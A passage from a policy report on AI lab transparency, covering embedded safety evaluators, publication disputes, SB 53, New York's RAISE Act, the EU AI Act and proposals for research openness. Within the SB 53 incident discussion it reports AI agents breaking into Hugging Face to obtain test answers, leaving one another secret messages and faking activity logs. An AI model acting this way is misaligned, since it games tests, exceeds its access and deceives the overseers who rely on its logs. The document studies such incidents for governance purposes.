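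OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles included time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, but less so for a finding about how a company behaves, because the public may need to hear about it whether or not the company has since improved.

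Rules on talking to employees may matter as much as rules on documents. Apollo Research can have substantive conversations only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

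Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the records. If it can't see those records and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but it also gives employees less reason to risk speaking, only weeks after the company dismissed a safety researcher who had been METR's contact.

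Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own part, writing that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access as it goes along, and it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is a clever condition because outsiders can learn something from each refusal.

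### The dispute over who controls the reports

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the companies' negotiations with evaluators. Until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. By 8 October, some of Anthropic's talks seemed to have moved on. A week later, Anthropic announced the agreement that gave METR the right to publish without a veto.

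The companies worried mainly that a report might reveal trade secrets, or that an evaluator who had worked inside one company might take them to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Both ideas would do some harm. Employees would be less candid with a minder in the room. A ban on working at two companies would prevent METR's team, which now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, from doing another study like the Frontier Risk Report. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's rules now include, address the worry about rivals while still allowing comparisons between companies.

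Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, and that it reviews and approves reports only from newer firms. That doesn't fit Jurkovic and colleagues' review very well, because METR had worked with Anthropic for some time and Anthropic still had the right to veto the review. This is probably because they had agreed the terms earlier, since Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms. OpenAI likewise said it did not want to approve whole reports, a change from June.

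Two anonymous sources are not many, but the written agreements support the general picture. Over about six months, evaluators went from needing approval for some reports to being able to publish over a company's objections, but the companies still controlled much of the evidence.

### METR's independence

Anthropic compared METR's position with that of bank examiners, whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial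 auditors would probably disqualify METR.

The point about authority is hard to answer because Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement if it disliked a report, and only a law could change that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

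The evidence so far gives less support to the concern about closeness between evaluators and developers. METR publicly called Anthropic's case inadequate for ruling out misalignment and told readers how the private evidence differed from the public version, which an evaluator protecting the company would be unlikely to do. But outsiders can't tell what METR decided not to write, and a less scrupulous evaluator could produce a reassuring report under the same terms. More firms are entering the field, some much larger than METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

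Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposes that evaluators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement. A careless or overly friendly evaluator would also be much easier to spot.

### How much access can replace

Cotra says that anyone who carefully reads METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in can interpret the events about as well as she can, although METR did not share its prompts or code. Ten weeks later, METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its report on Anthropic's pace of research. The most likely reason for the difference is the subject. A company can explain an accident without telling competitors much about how to build a better model, but explaining why its research has sped up may give them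 exactly the information they want.

Access has therefore been a good substitute for publication when checking a company's claims about a particular risk. In one respect it has been better, because someone who had read both versions pointed out that the company's private evidence was worse than its public evidence, which a company is unlikely to say in its own paper.

Access does much less to spread useful knowledge. According to Cotra, researchers at competing companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. An evaluator who sees a good monitoring method at Anthropic can't simply take it to OpenAI, and a university researcher can't improve a method that only an evaluator has seen.

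The agreements also leave out many questions that matter to the public. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. None covers the economic research that former employees say the company was reluctant to publish, or whether the company should build models with less readable reasoning. An evaluator could help people understand that choice, but would need permission to tell them about it while the company was still deciding. Transluce, which will spend its six weeks inside OpenAI, writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency".

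## What disclosure laws and government agreements make public

Anthropic agreed to let METR study it from the inside but refused to show the same evidence to a committee of the House of Commons. A law can take that choice away from the company. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since 2025, the European Union's AI Act covers the largest models, and the White House has made two voluntary arrangements with developers.

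These laws and agreements require companies to publish safety policies and some facts about the models they release. Most of the information they require about unreleased models goes to officials in confidence. None requires a company to publish the algorithms or architecture behind a model, although the EU does require a public summary of the training data.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A rule of thumb, $C \approx 6ND$, estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate,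 a model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, just over the threshold.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human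 supervision, or escaping control.

When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. OpenAI could have met this requirement for Astra without mentioning the model's architecture, unless the company's risk assessment covered it.

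Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", and that safety requires verified compliance. That is slightly unfair, because a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 doesn't require an audit, only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category.

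Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published promises. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and part of the disagreement was over what the framework meant. A company worried about such accusations may prefer to write vague promises, which are harder to break.

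Evidence on compliance is otherwise thin. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This was a remark, not a study result, but she would probably have known if the state had checked. Outsiders can't fully study compliance because the companies send some of the required documents only to the state.

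### Why the Hugging Face break-in went unreported

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, tampers with them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
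- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, nobody was hurt, so only the rule on deception was likely to apply. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the incident might meet parts of the definition but doubted that it met all of it. One difficulty was that public reporting didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

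Better evidence on that point came out later in August. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer, so the argument for a compulsory report became stronger after Snow spoke. OpenAI could still argue that agents trying to steal test answers did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

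California's attorney general is investigating, and members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI with little success. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered the law. OpenAI then asked for a stronger law. It had opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

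Even if OpenAI had been required to file a report, the public would have had no right to read it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with the legislature, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymised summary each year. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

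California has since begun to prepare for audits. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September, one to certify independent organisations that review models for safety and one to set standards for AI auditors. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire these reviewers or auditors, since *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published in November, still lists mandatory independent testing as a recommendation.

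### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet study whether companies comply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature made the final version similar to California's law after Hochul objected that the original was too broad and not specific enough.

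New York will require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, as California does. They will also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's law differs from California's mainly in how the state learns of problems and what it can do about them. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the amending bill, says developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened. As in California, these reports are exempt from public-records requests.

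A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and the department can write further rules. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says large developers will pay towards the office's costs. With its own income and the power to make rules, the office may be able to ask for more precise frameworks than California gets.

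Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, considers compulsory transparency the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Trust but Verify*. Governments that regulate AI too early may be stuck with bad rules, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. Disclosure can produce the evidence governments need to choose better rules later. This plan is sensible, but in the Hugging Face case the evidence came from OpenAI's own announcement and an investigation it had agreed to, not from the law.

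### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Any company that places such a model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the main public datasets and the top 10% of internet domains from which the company collected content, ranked by the amount collected. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Readers can learn from the summary whether a newspaper's website was a major source, but not how the company filtered or combined the data.

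The company must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the architecture, the training methods, and the key design choices with the reasons for them. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI why it chose Astra's design, which is almost exactly what the American legislator would have wanted to know. But the office must protect any trade secrets in the answer.

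Developers of the most capable models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Officials may therefore hear about a model while the company is still training it. SB 53 doesn't require such early notice.

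Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing other models (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). The code also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on severity.

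The public gets less, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Europeans may therefore be entitled only to a summary of a framework that Californians can read in full, apart from redactions.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. But models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The low marks for training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index are therefore not evidence that anyone broke the Act, since o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3 all came out before the duties began.

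A company can also avoid most of these duties for a particular model by keeping it out of Europe. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that companies have sometimes released models there late or not at all.

### Federal moves against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "50 discordant" state standards for AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

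An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* described a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers of leading models to disclose risks. But Mission Local reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. In November, Singer and colleagues were advising California on how to implement SB 53.

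A federal standard could also leave California with less information, even if SB 53 survives in court. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, even if companies then report only to the federal government. New York guards against this, according to PolicyRisk, by requiring developers that follow an approved federal standard to send the state the same reports at the same time.

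### Early access and the White House Accord

The federal government has also obtained some access to models for itself. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After these events, companies may not feel free to decline an examination under the voluntary framework.

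The public knows very little about how the framework operates. The Information reported in early November that officials would not release details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies are complying or judge whether the government's tests are any good. If officials examine a model and allow its release, people may reasonably take this as a sign that it is safe, without knowing what the officials looked for.

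In September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check.

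It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept these commitments. The announced deadlines cover teams, auditors and standards, but hiring an auditor informs the public only if the auditor or the company publishes the results.

### What reaches the public and what reaches officials

| | Who is covered | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework; report with each release | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months |
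| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same companies, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of internal-use risks |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (duties since August 2025) | Companies placing general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above $10^{25}$ operations | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation on request; notice of very large models; incident reports and, from signatories, model reports |
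| Federal early access (ordered June 2026) | Developers of the most capable models, but the details are secret | Nothing guaranteed | Access to models up to 30 days before release |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies have accepted the auditor deadline | No publication date announced | Minimum control standards due in January 2027 |

### Before a model is released

In a 2025 review of more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the EU, Stix and colleagues found that the existing wording could often cover internal deployment. In most of the texts, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and a few definitions expressly included internal use.

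SB 53, which California enacted later that year, rules out this reading for its transparency reports. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is for that party to help develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, and even let METR test it, without having to publish a report.

Other parts of the law do cover internal use. They require a company's published framework to explain how it manages the risks, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public therefore learns a company's general policy, and officials may also learn something about how that policy is working.

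Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 1 February, sends California's officials its quarterly summary on 31 March and releases the model on 1 September. The officials might learn about the risks after two months. The first compulsory public report on the model would be due only at release, seven months after internal use began, and would never be due if the company didn't release the model.

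Neither American law requires a company to announce its early experiments or its decision to train a large model, which is when the legislator had the best chance of keeping reasoning readable without giving up much. The EU does somewhat better, because the Commission may receive notice before training ends. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service. It is unclear whether a model that helps build the company's next product would count as essential.

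Charnock and colleagues propose a more specific list of facts that companies should disclose. They reject Stix and colleagues' definition of internal deployment because it excludes models that customers can also buy. They instead include any model that does "privileged" work within the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems. This seems better for regulation, because otherwise a company could exempt a model by selling it, even if its own staff used the model with far more powerful permissions than customers get.

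| Category | What companies should disclose, for example | What publication might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on AI research tasks; their share of the computing power used to run models internally | Research strategy and forthcoming models |
| Usage | What the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on training systems a person reviews | Proprietary working methods |
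| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; how it tests its safeguards; how the models score on tests for misalignment | Weaknesses that an attacker, or a model, could exploit |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; how often the company reviews its rules | Poor procedures |

They would ask companies to start with four items that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

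1. which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond;
2. how the abilities of internal models broadly differ from those of public ones;
3. what safety measures apply to internal models;
4. what proportion of changes to the training systems for frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

A company's SB 53 framework may already cover parts of the first and third in general terms. But the company doesn't have to disclose how much more capable the internal models are, or what proportion of their changes people review. Those figures would be especially useful to legislators. If human review fell from 90% of changes to 20% in a year, legislators would learn that the company was relying much more on its models to supervise themselves or one another, but they would learn nothing about the algorithms.

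Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to the system card, which appears only when a company releases a model. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

They acknowledge that such reports are hard to verify, but think companies would have little incentive to mislead because the reports create a written record. That is too optimistic for confidential reports. A written record deters a company only if somebody is likely to compare it with the facts, and SB 53 allows only officials who specifically need internal-use reports to see them.

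### Trade secrets

SB 53 lets companies redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A company must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose their training methods, so this exemption matters more for evidence about risk. If a company removes an example of its monitoring failing, readers see only the company's explanation, with no outsider like METR to judge whether the removal was justified.

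The ban on misleading statements provides some protection against selective redaction. A company that published every reassuring result and redacted every alarming one could mislead people without writing anything false, so the attorney general might have a case. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. To show that a statement failed that test, the attorney general would probably need the unredacted document, which is a good reason to make companies keep it.

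### Employees who report concerns

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has left something out of its disclosures. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bans contracts that would stop those employees from making such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

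If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This standard is demanding and could help someone whose employer gives only vague reasons for dismissing them.

However, the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger may not qualify. They could still report a legal violation under California's general whistleblower law, but not every dangerous practice is illegal.

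This part of SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so a safety researcher in Korbak's position would get no protection from it for telling METR about a danger.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that whistleblower protections were common but that New York's RAISE Act had none. The EU gives whistleblowers broader protection than California does. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect people who go to the press, for example if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or if the authorities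 fail to act on an earlier report. But the directive is EU law, and most of the frontier developers' researchers work in the United States.

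## Proposals for making more AI research public

Proposals for more openness than the law requires range from publishing nearly all frontier research to paying universities to build their own models. Few have been properly tested, so most arguments for or against them are based on reasoning about how they would work.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project designed its transparency options for Plan A, its proposed agreement between the United States and China. Each government would have to check on the other's companies, so some foreigners would see American research in any case. It is an open question who else should see it, and total research transparency would let almost everyone see it.

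Companies would train models and run experiments in research data centres, separate from the ones that serve customers. They would keep ownership of the equipment, while American and Chinese auditors made sure that they recorded everything they did there. The records would go into three databases:

- A closed database would hold the model weights, the numbers that models compute as they run, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody could look at these directly, including the company's own researchers.
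- An internal database would hold the rest, such as code, prompts and the AI systems' chains of thought. Researchers on the site could read it.
- A public database would record everything that entered or left the site.

An outsider could ask for anything in the internal database, such as the code for a new design with unreadable reasoning, or have an AI search the database and write a short report. The answer would also go into the public database, where anyone could read it for free. Outsiders could buy computing time on the site and run experiments on a half-trained model, as the company's staff do.

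All this information would leave through a connection limited to about 1 megabyte a second, and people would bid for space on it. The limit is there to stop anyone from smuggling out a model's weights. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) gives the size of one very large model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as 2.4 trillion parameters. (Alibaba lets anyone download it, so it serves here only as an example of size.) If each parameter takes up one byte, the time needed to send the whole file is

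$$t = \frac{2.4 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 2.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{days}.$$

Algorithms are far smaller:

| What someone sends | Approximate size | Time, using the whole connection |
|---|---|---|
| A description of an idea in a few sentences | 500 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A program of 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds |
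| A model with 100 billion parameters | 100 gigabytes | 28 hours |
| A model with 2.4 trillion parameters | 2.4 terabytes | 28 days |

A spy could easily wait four weeks, so the limit works only together with the bidding and the public record. A thief who won 1% of the connection would need more than seven years to send the largest file, and anyone could examine the data being sent. Smaller models would be much less safe from theft. The limit doesn't protect algorithms, and the AI Futures Project doesn't expect it to.

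The limit could also restrict what the public learns. One megabyte holds roughly 170,000 English words, far more than a company's human researchers write in a second. But 100,000 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes a token, would produce 20 megabytes a second. Outsiders could then take out at most a twentieth of the agents' reasoning and would have to rely on AI-written summaries for the rest. A rich company could also outbid its critics for space, so the auction would need rules to prevent that.

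### Objections to the full version

If AI research were public, regulators could enforce rules much more easily. Cotra points out that they wouldn't need to define every borderline case in advance, because anyone could see what a company was doing and object.

But people would still disagree about what to ban. In one of the AI Futures Project's examples, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly and start a frantic debate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay that quotes this example, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute between governments. This is a serious gap, because governments can see the same evidence and still want different things.

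Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, argues that Plan A weakens property rights and gives states dangerous new powers over research. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the American government can already take over a company's work or block its sales, and that publishing the evidence would let citizens check how officials use such powers. This is a fair answer for a country with a free press and independent courts, but it is less convincing for China, where people who read the evidence may not be free to criticise the regulator.

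The two sides partly agree about money. The project accepts that its policies, especially this one, would dramatically cut AI companies' profits.

The full version would also be hard to undo, because even if a government stopped publishing new research, it could not take back the methods people had already copied.

Cotra likes the proposal but calls it "a very tall order", because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. She thinks the most likely outcome is a more limited system based on outside auditors.

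### Filtered transparency and algorithmic security

The AI Futures Project also describes two arrangements that are more secretive. In filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site, where American and Chinese auditors can see enough to judge whether the work is safe. The auditors write reports, and both sides approve what the public can read. When researchers go home at the end of their stay, they take what they remember with them.

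Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside. Even reports are a risk, because someone could hide part of a model's weights in the text, so the public would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

| | Who sees the research | What leaves the research site | Progress in training methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone, except for weights and other closed data | Whatever people request, within the limit; weights for serving customers | About 67% |
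| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the site | Approved reports; people and their memories; weights for serving customers | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors confined to the site | Weights for serving customers | About 14% |

The percentages are guesses by the AI Futures Project, which calls them very rough. It says that its members are not security experts and asks people who are to make better estimates. The figures have no time limit, so a method that leaks in a week counts the same as one that leaks after three years. The figure for total research transparency is below 100%, presumably because some progress comes from better training data, part of which would stay in the closed database.

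*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research institute RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Suppose the companies in the agreement made a threefold gain in one year, and a secret project elsewhere made no progress of its own but received the guessed share $f$ of theirs. Its gain would be $3^f$, or about 2.1 times under total research transparency, 1.7 under filtered transparency and 1.2 under algorithmic security. On these numbers, filtered transparency gives up most public scrutiny for a fairly modest gain in secrecy.

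The RAND report supports the order of the three guesses but can't confirm the numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found that some of the most valuable ideas are also among the easiest to pass on. Workshop participants thought an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company might need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on employees' travel and communications to protect ideas from the most capable governments. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and require government help.

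The choice therefore depends on whether one worries more about secret projects or bad regulation. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation, but its members disagreed about secret projects while writing *Plan A*. Its suggestions for further work on the plan include studying whether filtered transparency would be much easier to achieve politically and still bring many of the benefits. It might, if the auditors were good and their reports detailed. METR's experience with redactions suggests that getting enough detail into the reports would be the hard part.

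*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes sharing the models instead of the research. Once a company began using a model internally, it would have to offer the model to researchers at competing companies. A company could then no longer build its next model using a better model than its rivals had access to. Anthropic's decision in August 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude suggests that companies would resist. The rule would help rivals learn what a hidden model can do, but not how the company made it, and the public might learn nothing.

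### Publication after a fixed delay

A company could keep a training method secret for a set time and then publish it. Similarly, patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. Google DeepMind reportedly delays some papers by six months, but the policy is voluntary and the company decides which papers it covers.

The delay lets the developer keep part of its lead. If algorithms continue to halve the necessary computing power every eight months, a competitor who relies entirely on methods published after $d$ months needs

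$$2^{d/8}$$

times as much computing power as the leader to reach the same performance. That is about 1.7 times after six months, 2.8 times after a year and 8 times after two years. A competitor that does its own research would need less. If progress doubled in speed, a one-year delay would give the leader the advantage that two years gives it now, so a law with a fixed delay would become more generous to companies as research sped up.

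According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some methods give their owners an advantage for only weeks, others for years. Delaying publication of every method by the same amount of time would keep some secret long after that advantage had ended and reveal others while they were still valuable.

The starting date of a publication delay matters as much as its length. If the delay started when a company released a product, the company could keep the methods behind a model it never released secret forever. It would be better to start the delay when the company first used a method in a large training run. Even then, if a company began training a model with unreadable reasoning in January and sold it in July, a one-year delay would mean the paper came out six months after the product.

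The company could solve much of this problem by announcing the choice and its likely effect on monitoring in January, then publishing the recipe a year later. Delay also works badly for news about what models can do. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose breakthrough abilities soon after they notice them, so the public can prepare.

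Outsiders would also need a way to check that the company was keeping its promise. The company could deposit each paper with a trusted body, or publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. Anyone could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the paper hadn't been changed. But it wouldn't show whether the company had left some research unwritten, so somebody would have to inspect the company's research records from time to time.

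A deadline would also stop companies from waiting for the most favorable time to publish safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that they might hold back good safety work until the public cares more about safety and publication would do more for their reputations.

### Publishing safety findings and keeping methods secret

A company could publish its safety findings as soon as they are ready and keep its training methods secret. This would avoid most of the objections about helping rivals and losing profits, which apply mainly to the methods.

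Safety research can be hard to separate from capabilities research, since some of it, such as RLHF, also makes models more useful. If companies alone decided which research counted as safety, they could use this overlap to keep a lot of it secret. An independent reviewer would have to settle the difficult cases, but companies might not trust one with their secrets.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that companies should test each model both with and without its safeguards and report both results. Suppose a model without safeguards gives useful help with a biological weapon in 60% of tests, and the version on sale does so in 1%. A company that reported only the 1% would hide how much the product's safety depends on safeguards that someone might get around. Reporting only the 60% would make the product look much more dangerous than it is.

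According to the same proposal, companies rarely run both kinds of test and often describe their results too vaguely to help policymakers. The proposal would require companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and would set minimum standards for what the public sees. This division seems sensible, though the public version should include both headline figures, since they reveal little about how to attack anyone.

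### Regular reports on automated research

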